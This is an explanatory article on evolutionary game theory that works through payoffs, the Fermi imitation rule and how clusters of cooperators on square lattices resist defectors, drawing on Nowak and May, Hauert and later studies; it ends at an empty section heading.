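# Network reciprocity on square lattices: how clusters protect cooperators and guilt-prone players from defectors

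## The game, the two kinds of population and how strategies spread

Network reciprocity is a mechanism that lets cooperation survive when players interact only with their neighbours, because cooperators then meet other cooperators more often than they would by chance. It is one of several explanations that evolutionary game theory offers for cooperation among self-interested individuals; others rely on kinship, repeated interaction, reputation or punishment. Evolutionary game theory goes back to the 1970s, when John Maynard Smith and George Price asked which behaviours spread if successful players leave more offspring or attract more imitators, rather than what a perfectly rational player would do.

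Researchers usually study network reciprocity by comparing the same game in two kinds of population. In a well-mixed population, every player is equally likely to meet every other, and players who always cooperate die out. On a square lattice, a grid whose edges join up so that everyone has the same number of neighbours, players interact only with their neighbours, and cooperators can sometimes survive in clusters. In *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025) used this comparison to ask whether a tendency to feel guilty after cheating could also spread.

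### The game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A defector whose partner cooperates gets T, the temptation payoff, and the exploited partner gets S, the sucker's payoff. Two cooperators get the reward R each, and two defectors get the punishment P each, with T > R > P > S. Defecting gives a higher payoff against a cooperator, because T > R, and against a defector, because P > S. A player who cares only about payoff therefore defects, and two such players get P each when they could have had R.

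The donation game is a special case with only two numbers in it. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b, with b larger than c, while defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. Two pairs of values matter most for the guilt model, b = 2 and b = 4, both with c = 1:

| Payoff | In terms of b and c | b = 2, c = 1 | b = 4, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (I defect, you cooperate) | b | 2 | 4 |
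| R (we both cooperate) | b − c | 1 | 3 |
| P (we both defect) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S (I cooperate, you defect) | −c | −1 | −1 |

Raising b from 2 to 4 triples what two cooperators earn, but it does not change how much a player loses by switching from defection to cooperation. The loss is T − R = c against a cooperator and P − S = c against a defector. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, point out that this equality, which game theorists call "equal gains from switching", is peculiar to the donation game. In other Prisoner's Dilemmas the two losses can differ.

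Other papers scale payoffs differently, so their numbers can't be compared directly with those used here. In *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*, Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2025) study players who can signal their intentions before a donation game. They divide every payoff by b − c, which gives R = 1, P = 0, S = −r and T = 1 + r, where r = c/(b − c) measures how harsh the dilemma is. With c = 1, r is 1 when b = 2 and 1/3 when b = 4. Both are harsher than the r = 0.2 that Song and colleagues call a strong dilemma, where the benefit is six times the cost.

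An older convention, from a 1992 lattice study by Martin Nowak and Robert May, sets R = 1 and P = S = 0 and varies only T. *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (Szabó and Tőke) and *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games* (Segovia-Martin, 2026) both use it. A cooperator who meets a defector then earns the same as a defector would, so the game is a borderline Prisoner's Dilemma and is easier on cooperators than a strict one.

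Cimpeanu and colleagues let each pair play Ω rounds, ten in their main results, and average the payoffs per round. Repeated play adds another condition, 2R > T + S, which ensures that two players earn more by cooperating every round than by taking turns exploiting each other. The donation game always meets this condition, because 2(b − c) is larger than b − c.

Averaging payoffs over rounds makes no difference for players who do the same thing every round, but it matters for players who change course, as some guilt-prone players do. A defector who faces an unconditional cooperator gets b per round whether they play one round or ten. Now suppose a player defects in the first round and cooperates in the other nine against an unconditional cooperator, with b = 2 and c = 1. Leaving out any cost of guilt, the player averages (2 + 9 × 1)/10 = 1.1 per round and the partner averages (−1 + 9 × 1)/10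 = 0.8. The single defection leaves a gap of 0.3 per round, which would shrink to 0.03 over a hundred rounds.

### Copying

Evolutionary models treat payoff as fitness. Traulsen and Hauert distinguish a biological reading, where genes fix the strategy and types with higher payoffs have more offspring, from a cultural one, where people imitate those who do better. The guilt model uses the cultural reading, so its players look at how someone else is doing and may copy them, without working out the best strategy.

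The usual way to write it down is the Fermi rule. A randomly chosen player compares its payoff with that of one other player (a neighbour, if there is a lattice) and copies that player's strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

where the gap is the other player's payoff minus one's own. The name comes from physics, where the same curve describes how particles fill energy levels. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, worked out what the rule implies for finite well-mixed populations.

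The selection strength β sets how strongly payoff differences affect copying. If β = 1 and the role model earns 1 more than the player, then e^(−1) is about 0.37 and the player copies with probability p = 1/1.37, or 73%. If the role model earns 1 less, the player still copies with a probability of 27%, so mistakes are common. At β = 0 payoffs have no influence and the probability is always 50%. When the role model earns 1 more, the probability is 52% at β = 0.1 and more than 99.99% at β = 10. Szabó and Tőke write the rule with a noise level K = 1/β, so their K = 0.1 corresponds to β = 10.

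The formula depends only on the payoff gap, so adding the same amount to everybody's payoff changes nothing. Multiplying all payoffs by a factor has the same effect as multiplying β by that factor, as *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) sets out. A value of β therefore means little without knowing the size of the payoffs.

In some models, strategies spread without randomness. Segovia-Martin's players, like Nowak and May's, look at all their neighbours and copy the one with the highest payoff if that payoff is higher than their own.

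### Why cooperators vanish from a well-mixed population

Write C for players who always cooperate and D for players who always defect, and let x be the share of C in a large well-mixed population. Each player meets a C with probability x and a D with probability 1 − x. In the donation game the average payoffs are:

C earns x(b − c) + (1 − x)(−c) = xb − c

D earns xb + (1 − x) × 0 = xb

D's payoff is exactly c higher than C's, whatever the fraction x of cooperators. Both types meet cooperators equally often and so receive the same average benefit, xb, but only C bears the cost c of helping. Because b cancels out of the comparison, raising it does not reduce D's advantage.

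In the replicator equation, the standard equation for very large populations, the share of C, x, changes at the rate −c·x(1 − x), which is negative as long as both types exist. With c = 1 and a population that starts out 99% cooperative, x falls to a half after about 4.6 units of time and to less than half a percent after ten. The average payoff, x(b − c), falls to zero with it, so everyone ends up poorer even though each player has adopted the individually more successful strategy.

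C is at a slightly greater disadvantage in a small population. Players do not play against themselves, so a C has one fewer cooperator to meet than a D, and D's payoff advantage grows to c + b/(N − 1), where N is the number of players. For N = 100, b = 2 and c = 1, the advantage is 1.02.

### Mutation, fixation and risk dominance

Copying cannot bring back a strategy that nobody plays any more. A finite population that only copies must therefore end up with everyone playing the same strategy, which is called fixation. To keep strategies from being lost for good, modellers add mutation, which gives each player a small probability of switching to a strategy picked at random.

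If mutations are rare enough, each new mutant's strategy either disappears or takes over before the next mutant appears. According to Traulsen and Hauert, this requires a mutation probability far below 1/N² in a population of N players, which means far below one in ten thousand for a hundred players. The population then never contains more than two strategies at once, and it moves from one uniform state to another. The fixation probabilities for every pair of strategies are enough to calculate how much time it spends in each state. A fixation probability is the chance that a single mutant's strategy takes over a population that plays something else. Cimpeanu and colleagues use this method to calculate their results for well-mixed populations.

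A mutant that is neither better nor worse than the rest takes over with probability 1/N. For C against D under the Fermi rule, the probability can be calculated exactly. With N = 100, β = 1, b = 2 and c = 1, a lone defector among cooperators takes over about 64% of the time, while a lone cooperator among defectors takes over about once in 10^44 attempts. When the lone defector fails, it is mostly because it copies a cooperator early on.

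Weak selection softens this. Traulsen and colleagues consider a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1 in a population of twenty. Start it with ten cooperators and their formula gives cooperation an 11% chance of taking over at β = 0.01, where pure chance would give 50%. At β = 0.1 the figure is below one in a billion. (They add up the payoffs from all nineteen opponents instead of averaging them, which is why such small values of β already bite.)

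Many pairs of strategies are less lopsided than C and D, because each does well where it is already common. Suppose strategy A earns 3 against itself and 0 against B, while B earns 1 against anybody. Then A does better than B once more than a third of the population plays A, and worse below that. Which of the two is stronger overall? The usual yardstick is risk dominance: A risk-dominates B if A earns more when the population is half A and half B. In the example A earns 1.5 and B earns 1, so A risk-dominates. In general, with π(X,Y) for what X earns against Y, the condition is

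π(A,A) + π(A,B) > π(B,A) + π(B,B)

In a large well-mixed population with the Fermi rule, the inequality holds exactly when a single A is more likely to take over a population of B than a single B is to take over a population of A. Traulsen and Hauert show that this is true at any selection strength. The inequality gives only the relative likelihood of the two takeovers, and both can be very unlikely. For C and D, the left side is (b − c) − c = b − 2c and the right side is b, so D risk-dominates C for every value of b.

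### The square lattice

On a square lattice, each player has a fixed place on a grid and plays with the four players directly above, below, left and right. The left edge of the grid joins the right edge and the top joins the bottom, so every player has four neighbours. Players also choose whom to copy from among these four. Cimpeanu and colleagues use a grid of 30 by 30, or 900 players. Song and colleagues use 200 by 200, and Szabó and Tőke use grids of up to 1,000 by 1,000 because chance fluctuations blur the results when a strategy is close to extinction.

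Some studies also count the four diagonal neighbours, for a total of eight. Segovia-Martin does so on a 100 by 100 grid, and Szabó and Tőke do so in one of the two versions of their model. They also have every player play one game against itself, which gives each cooperator an extra R and each defector an extra P, which is zero. Thresholds from such a model do not apply unchanged to a four-neighbour grid without self-play.

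On the lattice, a player's payoff is normally the sum over its neighbours. With four neighbours, k of them cooperating, a D earns kb and a C earns kb − 4c. The calculation for the well-mixed population relied on k being, on average, the same for both types, but on a lattice it can differ. With b = 2 and c = 1, a C surrounded by Cs earns 4, while a D surrounded by Ds earns nothing.

Cimpeanu and colleagues set β = 1 for both the well-mixed population and the lattice, but they average payoffs over opponents in the well-mixed calculation and add them up over four neighbours on the lattice. The same advantage per opponent therefore counts four times as much on the lattice. An advantage of 1 per opponent leads to copying 73% of the time in the well-mixed population and 98% of the time on the lattice. Some of the difference between their two sets of results could come from this stronger selection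 rather than from the neighbourhoods.

Interacting only with neighbours does not guarantee that cooperators are protected. A single D surrounded by Cs has the highest payoff on the lattice. With b = 2 it earns 8, while each of its four C neighbours earns 3 × 2 − 4 = 2. At β = 1, a C that compares itself with this D copies it with a probability of 99.8%. Once a neighbour copies it, the D has only three cooperators left to exploit, and its payoff drops from 8 to 6. Szabó and Tőke describe this as a kind of retaliation, although no player in their model actually retaliates.

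## Network reciprocity: how a cluster of cooperators holds its border

Unlike the lone defector, a cooperator earns more when its neighbours copy it. Network reciprocity arises from this difference, because copying between neighbours groups cooperators together more than chance would. Suppose half of the 900 players on a 30 by 30 lattice cooperate. If they are placed at random, each has about two cooperating neighbours on average. If they fill a band 15 columns wide, 390 of the 450 cooperators have four cooperating neighbours and the other 60 have three. A connected patch of players with the same strategy, like this band, is called a cluster.

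### Why it needs no memory, reputation or family ties

The word "reciprocity" is slightly misleading, since nobody on the lattice returns a favour. In direct reciprocity, two players meet repeatedly and each responds to what the other did before. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the partner's last move. Such strategies can sustain cooperation if the probability of another round is higher than c/b. In indirect reciprocity, people help those who have a reputation for helping others, which requires someone to watch and tell others.

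A C on the lattice cooperates with all its neighbours, even a defector that has exploited it a hundred times. The ecologist Robert May, in *Necessity and Chance*, a 1994 lecture on chaos in biology, calls the players in such models memoryless. Neighbours meet repeatedly, but neither C nor D makes any use of past encounters.

Kin selection is closer to network reciprocity. A gene for helping can spread if the help goes to relatives, who are likely to carry the same gene, and if their degree of relatedness exceeds c/b. Neighbours on a lattice are alike for a similar reason, because one often got its strategy from the other. In the biological reading of the model, offspring settle next to their parents, so neighbours really are relatives and the two explanations overlap, but in the cultural reading neighbours need not be related.

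Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’*, sort the mechanisms in a similar way. They calculate that direct reciprocity and reputation reduce only what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, while kin selection, group selection and network reciprocity also reduce what a player loses by cooperating with a defector.

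### The argument in steps

The usual argument for network reciprocity runs like this:

1. Players play only with their neighbours.
2. They copy strategies only from neighbours, and they copy a neighbour more readily the better it is doing.
3. A strategy therefore spreads from one site to the sites next to it, and players with the same strategy end up side by side.
4. Cooperators who sit side by side earn b − c from each other. Defectors who sit side by side earn nothing from each other.
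5. Cooperators inside a cluster, and often those on its border, therefore earn more than the defectors they face, and the defectors tend to copy them.

Steps 1 to 3 do not favour cooperators. Defectors form clusters too, and even players who copy at random end up in patches. The difference arises at step 4. *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity* (2026), which models players who pass on help they have received, also finds that defectors gather in clusters but get no benefit from it, because mutual defection gives a payoff of zero.

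Step 5 is the one that can fail, because a cooperator on the border also bears the cost of cooperating with defectors. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman (2011) explain in *The topological issues of cooperation* how the cluster is supposed to survive this. Only defectors at the border have cooperators to exploit. Border cooperators may well earn less than these defectors, but the cooperators behind them should earn more than the defectors do, so a border cooperator does better to imitate the cooperator behind it than the defector in front.

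A cluster of cooperators can hold its border in two ways. Either the border cooperator earns more than the defector it faces, or it earns less but keeps cooperating because it copies a higher-earning neighbour inside the cluster. The second way requires a cluster large enough to have an interior. In the public goods game of *Performance appraisal promotes cooperation in spatial public goods games* (2026), where players pay into a shared pot, very small clusters collapse because they have no high-earning players inside to support the border.

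### Four neighbours in the donation game

If a border C has n cooperating neighbours and the D it faces has m, the C earns more when (n − m)b is larger than 4c. The table applies this condition to the five basic situations, with c = 1 in the last two columns.

| Where a C and a D face each other | C earns | D earns | C is ahead if | b = 2 (C, D) | b = 4 (C, D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone C among Ds | −4c | b | never | −4, 2 | −4, 4 |
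| Corner of a block of Cs | 2b − 4c | b | b > 4c | 0, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Straight border | 3b − 4c | b | b > 2c | 2, 2 | 8, 4 |
| Corner of a block of Ds | 3b − 4c | 2b | b > 4c | 2, 4 | 8, 8 |
| Lone D among Cs | 3b − 4c | 4b | never | 2, 8 | 8, 16 |

A lone C has no cooperating neighbours to benefit from, and a lone D has four to exploit, so raising b does not help the cooperator in either case. At corners and straight borders, the outcome depends on b. A C that touches a defector has at most three cooperating neighbours (n ≤ 3), and a D that touches a cooperator has at least one (m ≥ 1), so n − m is at most 2. A straight border reaches this maximum, so it is the best position a C can have against a D. If b is no larger than 2c, no C can earn more than a neighbouring D, however the players are arranged.

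Kuperman and Risau-Gusman derive the same kind of condition for any number of neighbours k. Translated into the donation game, it is (n − m)b > kc, where n − m is at most k − 2.

The two values of b in the guilt model happen to be on the boundaries. At b = 2 the two sides of a straight border tie, and at b = 4 they tie at the corners. Under the Fermi rule a tie favours neither side. At b = 4 and β = 1, a D at a straight border that compares itself with the C opposite copies it 98% of the time, while the C copies the D 2% of the time. The two players are equally likely to be picked to compare themselves with each other, so the side that earns more gains ground on average.

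This holds for a straight border, but a straight border doesn't stay straight by itself. If b = 4 and a single D on the border switches to C, the new C has only one cooperating neighbour and earns 0, while the Ds on either side of it now touch two cooperators each and earn 8. If a single C on the border switches to D instead, the new D has three cooperating neighbours and earns 12, while the Cs on either side of it drop from 8 to 4. In both cases, some defectors earn more than cooperators next to them.

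Simulations show the same weakness. A demonstration on EvoLudo, Christoph Hauert's online laboratory for evolutionary games, starts with a broad straight stripe of cooperators, at payoffs where cooperators can only just persist. Defectors can't get through the straight border, but cooperators can push outwards. They push unevenly, which makes the border ragged and lets defectors in. Small clusters of cooperators break off and move through the defectors' territory, where some grow and split in two and others disappear.

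*Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (Hauert, 2002) found that a cluster's corners predict the outcome on a whole lattice better than its straight borders do. It simulated 51 by 51 lattices for a wide range of payoffs, with several copying rules, starting from 20% or 80% cooperators. With four neighbours and few cooperators at the start, the boundary between payoffs that led to mostly C and those that led to mostly D ran roughly along the line where the corners of an isolated block can grow. With R = 1 and P = 0, this line is T = 2 + 2S, and in the donation game it is b = 4c. The lattice therefore helps cooperators reliably only when b is more than four times c, which is twice what the straight border requires.

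### A test for any two strategies

The straight-border comparison works for any pair of strategies, and the guilt-prone players need it in this general form. Let players of strategy A fill one side of a straight border and players of strategy B the other. An A on the border has three neighbours of its own kind and one B, and a B on the border has three Bs and one A. With π(X,Y) again standing for what X earns against Y, the A earns more if

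3π(A,A) + π(A,B) > π(B,A) + 3π(B,B)

This is the straight-border test. It differs from risk dominance only in the two factors of 3, because the risk-dominance comparison assumes that each player meets both strategies equally often. One can also write it as

3[π(A,A) − π(B,B)] + [π(A,B) − π(B,A)] > 0

The first bracket is how much better As do with each other than Bs do with each other, and the second is how much better A does than B when they meet. For C against D, the first bracket is b − c and the second is −(b + c), since D takes the benefit and C pays the cost. If the first bracket is counted once, as in risk dominance, C is behind by 2c. If it is counted three times, as at a straight border, C is ahead when b > 2c. When two strategies do equally well among their own kind, the first bracket is zero and both tests give the same answer, so a straight border doesn't protect the strategy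 that loses when they meet.

The test doesn't cover corners or ragged borders, and a strategy can pass it and still lose. In the textbook Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a C on a straight border earns 3 × 3 + 0 = 9 and the D opposite earns 5 + 3 × 1 = 8. But at the corner of a block, the C earns 6 and the D next to it still earns 8. Hauert lists these payoffs among those for which defectors take over the whole lattice.

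With eight neighbours instead of four, a player on a straight border has five neighbours of its own kind and three of the other, so a cooperator there earns 5b − 8c and a defector earns 3b. The cooperator is ahead only if b > 4c, compared with b > 2c for four neighbours, because it now faces three defectors instead of one, and each defector has three cooperators to exploit. With R = 1 and P = 0, the eight-neighbour condition is 5 + 3S > 3T. Hauert uses this condition, as does *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation* (2009), which adds that when it fails and players copy their best-off neighbour, the border freezes and the cooperators' clusters cannot grow.

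### Nowak and May's lattice

Nowak and May's 1992 model, which introduced the idea, is deterministic. Each player, C or D, plays its eight neighbours and itself. May suggests thinking of the players as organised groups that hold territories, which makes playing against oneself less odd. All players then update at the same time, each copying its best-scoring neighbour unless its own score was at least as high. Nowak and May use b for the temptation payoff, not for the benefit in the donation game. The other payoffs are R = 1 and S = P = 0, as before.

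Two score comparisons explain most of how the borders move. A C on a straight border plays with five other cooperators and itself and scores 6, while the D opposite scores 3b, so cooperators advance at straight borders if b < 2. A D at the corner of a block of defectors has five cooperating neighbours and scores 5b, while a C surrounded by cooperators scores 9, so blocks of defectors grow at their corners if 5b > 9, or b > 1.8. When b is between 1.8 and 2, cooperators gain at the straight borders and lose at the corners. Clusters of both kinds grow, collide and break apart, and the pattern never settles.

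The proportion of cooperators, however, barely changes. According to May, it fluctuates around 0.318 for almost all starting mixtures, and he shows a run on a 400 by 400 lattice that starts with 60% cooperators. The figure comes from a rough calculation for a special case, in which a single D sits in the middle of an endless field of Cs. The defectors' territory then grows into a symmetrical pattern like a Persian carpet, which becomes a full square each time the number of generations reaches a power of 2. Between two such moments the square grows at its corners while cooperators eat into its sides. Averaging the cooperators' share of the square over one such cycle gives

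4 ∫₀¹ s(1 − s)/(1 + s)² ds = 12 ln 2 − 8 ≈ 0.318

where s runs from 0 at the start of the cycle to 1 at its end. May admits that he and Nowak do not know why the formula also works for the irregular patterns that come out of random starts.

Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, a chapter of his textbook on evolutionary dynamics, works through the model without self-play. The range of perpetual change moves to b between 1.6 and about 1.67, and the cooperators' share settles at around 30%. A lone D takes over all eight neighbours in one step as soon as b is above 1, but what comes next depends on b:

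- Below 1.2, the nine defectors shrink back to one, and the pattern repeats every two steps.
- Between 1.2 and 1.4, they shrink to a cross of five and then to one, and the pattern repeats every three steps.
- Between 1.4 and 1.6, the square of nine stays as it is.
- Above 1.6, it grows.

A defector can outscore every neighbour and still fail to spread, because its copies lower each other's payoffs. A lone cooperator always disappears in one step. With four neighbours, Nowak again finds perpetual change, now between 4/3 and 3/2. From 3/2 to 2, clusters of cooperators still spread horizontally and vertically into a network that looks like railway lines. Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein, in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, derive five regimes from the local payoffs in a five-person version of the game. Defectors take over completely in one, and in the others cooperators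 survive as a majority in large domains or as a minority in small ones.

Nowak and May's payoffs are easier on cooperators than those of the donation game, in which a border C also pays the cost c for each defector it faces. In the donation game on the same lattice with self-play, cooperators advance along a straight border only if the benefit is more than three times the cost. In Nowak and May's scaling, that means the temptation must be below 1.5 instead of below 2. The results also depend on all players copying their best neighbour at the same time.

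### Blocks that defectors cannot invade

Clusters can also survive when they cannot grow. Szabó and Fáth (2007), in their review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, consider Nowak and May's payoffs with eight neighbours and no self-play. They report that a rectangular block of cooperators with sides at least three players long survives among defectors for any b between 5/3 and 8/3. With self-play, the range is 2 to 3.

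The smallest such block has nine players. Its centre has eight cooperating neighbours and scores 8, the four players in the middle of the sides score 5, and the corners score 3. The best-placed defector outside touches three cooperators and scores 3b. Once b exceeds 5/3, that defector outscores the side players and the block stops growing. But the other eight players all touch the centre, so they copy it and keep cooperating as long as 3b is below 8. A block of four has no centre. Its members score 3 each and the best-placed defector outside scores 2b, so the block disappears once b exceeds 1.5.

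*Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation* (2011) works out the thresholds for the donation game with eight neighbours:

| Benefit b compared with cost c | 2 by 2 block of Cs | 3 by 3 block of Cs |
|---|---|---|
| b > 8c | grows | grows |
| 4c < b < 8c | dies | grows |
| 1.6c < b < 4c | dies | survives without growing |
| b < 1.6c | dies | dies |

At b = 2 and c = 1, a block of nine cooperators would therefore survive without growing, even though its border players earn less than the defectors opposite them. A cooperator in the middle of a side earns 5 × 2 − 8 = 2, while the defector opposite earns 6.

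With four neighbours, the clusters that last have a different shape. Hauert notes that if players copy the best neighbour, clusters with purely diagonal borders are stable in a range where corners cannot grow, which in the donation game is b between 2c and 4c. At the boundary value b = 4 with c = 1, such a cluster can form from a 3 by 3 block of cooperators. The centre of the block earns 12, the middles of the sides 8 and the corners 4, while the defectors bordering it earn 4 each. The defectors opposite the middle of each side switch, because they see a neighbour with 8. Those opposite the corners stay as they are, because the corners earn the same as they do. The cluster is now a diamond of thirteen players. Its tips earn 0 and the cooperators along its slanting sides earn 4, while the defectors along those sides earn 8. The diamond then stays as it is, because every cooperator on the edge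 touches an interior player who earns 12, and no defector has a cooperating neighbour who earns more than it does.

A border like this is safe only because each player imitates its highest-earning neighbour. Under the Fermi rule, a cooperator on a slanting side picks one of its four neighbours at random, and two of the four are defectors who earn twice as much as it does.

Whether such blocks matter depends on how often they form. Segovia-Martin counted them in a January 2026 paper on what he calls topological traps. He used Nowak and May's payoffs on his eight-neighbour lattice, without self-play and with T between 1 and 2. For each value of T he did 1,000 runs of 100 steps, each starting with every player equally likely to be a C or a D. A program sorted the surviving clusters by shape. He then did the same on a network where each player's eight neighbours are picked at random, so that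 no compact blocks can exist.

On the lattice, 43% of players were cooperating at the end when T was 1.60, and 21% when T was 1.65. At T = 1.67 the share was about 0.02%, an average of about two cooperators per run on a lattice of 10,000 players. All the stable clusters that remained above T = 5/3 were filled rectangles with sides of at least three players. Since the smallest of these contains nine cooperators, at least three quarters of the runs at T = 1.67 must have ended with none. Even at low T, where clusters grow easily, cooperation stopped short of 100% because thin lines of defectors persisted between the clusters.

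Segovia-Martin concludes that cooperation collapses near T = 5/3 because the other shapes fail and too few blocks have formed, not because the blocks lose their ability to grow. That fits the decline between 1.60 and 1.66, where a 3 by 3 block can still expand but most other clusters cannot. It fits the final drop less well. By his own formula, the border of a block advances at a speed of 5 − 3T, which reaches zero at exactly 5/3, where the share of cooperators falls a thousandfold. The runs are also short for values of T just below 5/3. At T = 1.66 each lattice still contained about 65 changing clusters after 100 steps, and Nowak's simulations at 1.65 settle nearer 30% than 21%.

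On the random network, cooperation declined at much lower values of T, from about 92% at T = 1.10 to 19% at 1.45. But from 1.55 to 1.95 it held at around 0.1%, more than remained on the lattice above 5/3. Most of the surviving clusters were stars: one cooperator with eight cooperating neighbours, or two such hubs joined, with fourteen other neighbours between them. The hub earns 8, so its neighbours keep copying it even if it is the only cooperator they play with. Like the 3 by 3 block, the star contains a player whose neighbours all cooperate.

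Cooperators outside a cluster can endanger it. At T = 1.8, a defector that touches three members of a 3 by 3 block earns 5.4, well below the centre's 8. If the defector also touches two stray cooperators, it earns 9, and the block starts to lose players. Segovia-Martin finds that such strays do much of the damage in the first few steps, when cooperators and defectors are still mixed together.

Kuperman and Risau-Gusman had already warned that clusters alone can't explain when cooperation survives. They took regular networks, in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, and rewired them to change the clustering coefficient, which measures how often a player's neighbours are also each other's neighbours. They reasoned that if only cluster formation mattered, the share of cooperators would rise steadily with this coefficient, but it didn't. A square lattice and a fully random network,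 each with four neighbours per player, both have a coefficient of practically zero, yet they ended with very different shares of cooperators.

The starting mixture also mattered. When half the players cooperated at the start, the ordered networks always finished with more cooperators than the fully random ones. When only 10% did, cooperators died out more often on the ordered networks than on the random ones. Szabó and Fáth suggest this is likely because the chance that a random starting pattern contains a compact group of cooperators falls very quickly as cooperators become rarer.

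## When clusters fail: copying rules, noise and timing

In Nowak and May's model, every player copies its highest-earning neighbour without error, and all players update at the same time. In the guilt model, a player compares itself with one random neighbour and sometimes copies that neighbour even if the neighbour earns less. Changes like these can remove most of the protection that clusters offer.

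### One player at a time

In 1993 Huberman and Glance objected, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, that players in a social system rarely act in unison because there is no global clock. They repeated one of Nowak and May's runs on a 99 by 99 lattice, with a single defector in the middle and cooperators everywhere else. When all players updated together, the Persian carpet pattern appeared and was still there after 217 generations. They then recalculated the scores continuously and let at most one player in each small time step switch to the strategy of the highest scorer in its neighbourhood. Within about a hundred generations everybody defected. The same thing happened from every start that contained at least one defector.

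The timing of updates can determine whether cooperators advance at a straight border with defectors. When everyone switches together and T is below 2, a whole row of defectors turns cooperative in one step, and the new border is as straight as the old one. If only one defector turns, it sticks out and scores 4. The defectors on either side of it now touch four cooperators each and score 4T, while the best-placed cooperators behind it score 7. Once T is above 1.75, 4T is larger than 7, so the new cooperator goes back to defecting at its next update and the border stays where it was. Between 1.8 and 2, where Nowak and May found perpetual change, cooperators therefore keep losing ground at the corners and no longer make up for it by advancing at straight borders.

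Huberman and Glance also tried a version in which players act one at a time but on outdated scores. The longer the delay, the more cooperation survived.

Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that their essential results also hold in continuous time, when players sit at random positions in two or three dimensions, and when success is partly a matter of chance. A companion paper from the same year, *More Spatial Games*, explores these variations further and reports that a strategy with the higher average payoff can still steadily die out. This can happen because the average includes players far from any border, and players using the other strategy never compare themselves with them.

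Both sides were partly right, because they were discussing different payoffs. In *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) compared simultaneous updating with one-at-a-time updating under several copying rules. They fixed R = 1 and P = 0 and varied S from −1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05, which gives 1,681 games, and ran each game 100 times with 10,000 players. Timing hardly mattered when players copied a better-earning neighbour with a probability proportional to the payoff difference. When players copied their best neighbour, it mattered only in a small region with T above about 5/3 and S between 0 and about 0.3, which includes Huberman and Glance's game. *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation* makes the stronger claim that, on lattices, best-neighbour copying is the only rule whose outcome depends on timing.

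Updating can also be semi-synchronous, with only some of the players updating together. Saif and Gade (2009) studied one such case in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* and reported evidence of an abrupt transition. Timing is probably a minor issue for the guilt model, though, because its players follow a probabilistic rule.

### Noise and critical values

The copying rule is a much bigger problem for cooperators. In 1998, Szabó and Tőke replaced best-neighbour copying with the Fermi rule and updated one random player at a time. On the eight-neighbour lattice with self-play, Nowak and May's cooperators hold out until T reaches 2. Under the Fermi rule, cooperators died out somewhere below T = 1.4 at all three noise levels they tested (K = 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5). With four neighbours and self-play, cooperators died out above T = 1.847 at K = 0.1 and above T = 1.664 at K = 0.5. Just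 below these values, only small wandering colonies of cooperators remained.

Those four-neighbour figures favour cooperators mainly because they include self-play. Two cooperators side by side in a field of defectors score 2 each if they also play themselves, and a defector that touches only one of them scores T, which is less than 2. Without self-play, the two cooperators score 1 each, and the same defector scores more than they do whenever T is above 1. Pereira, Ferreira and colleagues (2024) ran the game both ways with four neighbours and β = 1 in *Social dilemmas, network reciprocity, and small-world property*, and cooperators survived over a smaller range of T without self-play.

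Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, used Nowak and May's payoffs without self-play, on lattices between 400 and 2,000 players wide. They measured the critical T, above which cooperators die out, at many noise levels (K). On the square lattice, the critical T peaks at about K = 0.32 and falls towards 1 as noise either disappears or becomes very large. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Conformity enhances network reciprocity in evolutionary social dilemmas*, report that cooperators die out above T = 1.037 when K = 0.1. Even at T = 1, where exploiting a cooperator gives no higher payoff than cooperating with it, only 64% of players cooperated.

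A likely reason that a little noise helps is that many comparisons at a ragged border are close. A corner cooperator with two cooperating neighbours scores 2, while a defector that also touches two cooperators scores 2T. At T = 1.037 the defector is ahead by 0.074. Without noise, a cooperator that compares itself with this defector always switches. At K = 0.1 it switches 68% of the time and at K = 0.32 only 56%, so the defector's small lead matters less. Larger differences still have almost their full effect at these noise levels, and they tend to favour cooperators with three cooperating neighbours. If K is much larger, the large differences stop mattering too.

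Cooperation also depends on the shape of the neighbourhood. On a square lattice with four neighbours, no two neighbours of a player are neighbours of each other, so the network contains no triangles. A defector that copies a cooperator may then have no other cooperating neighbour. Szabó and colleagues tried the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles joined at their corners, where each player also has four neighbours. There the critical T is 1.5 without noise and falls steadily as noise rises. Their preliminary results for the eight-neighbour square lattice looked similar. They also tried a lattice made of groups of four players, with many triangles inside each group but only single connections between groups. It behaved almost exactly like the plain square lattice. They conjecture that cooperators can survive without noise only if overlapping triangles run through the whole network.

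If ragged borders ruin cooperators, smoother borders should help them, and Szolnoki and Perc's main experiment supports this. They made some players conformists, who ignore payoffs and tend to adopt whatever most of their neighbours do. Conformists have no preference for cooperation, but on a lattice they straighten the borders, because a player who juts out past the border is outnumbered by neighbours using the other strategy. With enough conformists, cooperators dominated up to about T = 1.5. A few players who copy by payoff have to remain, since a population of only conformists drifts to all C or all D with equal probability. In a well-mixed population, by contrast, conformists never raised the average share of cooperators above one half.

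### Can cooperators hold out at b = 2 or b = 4?

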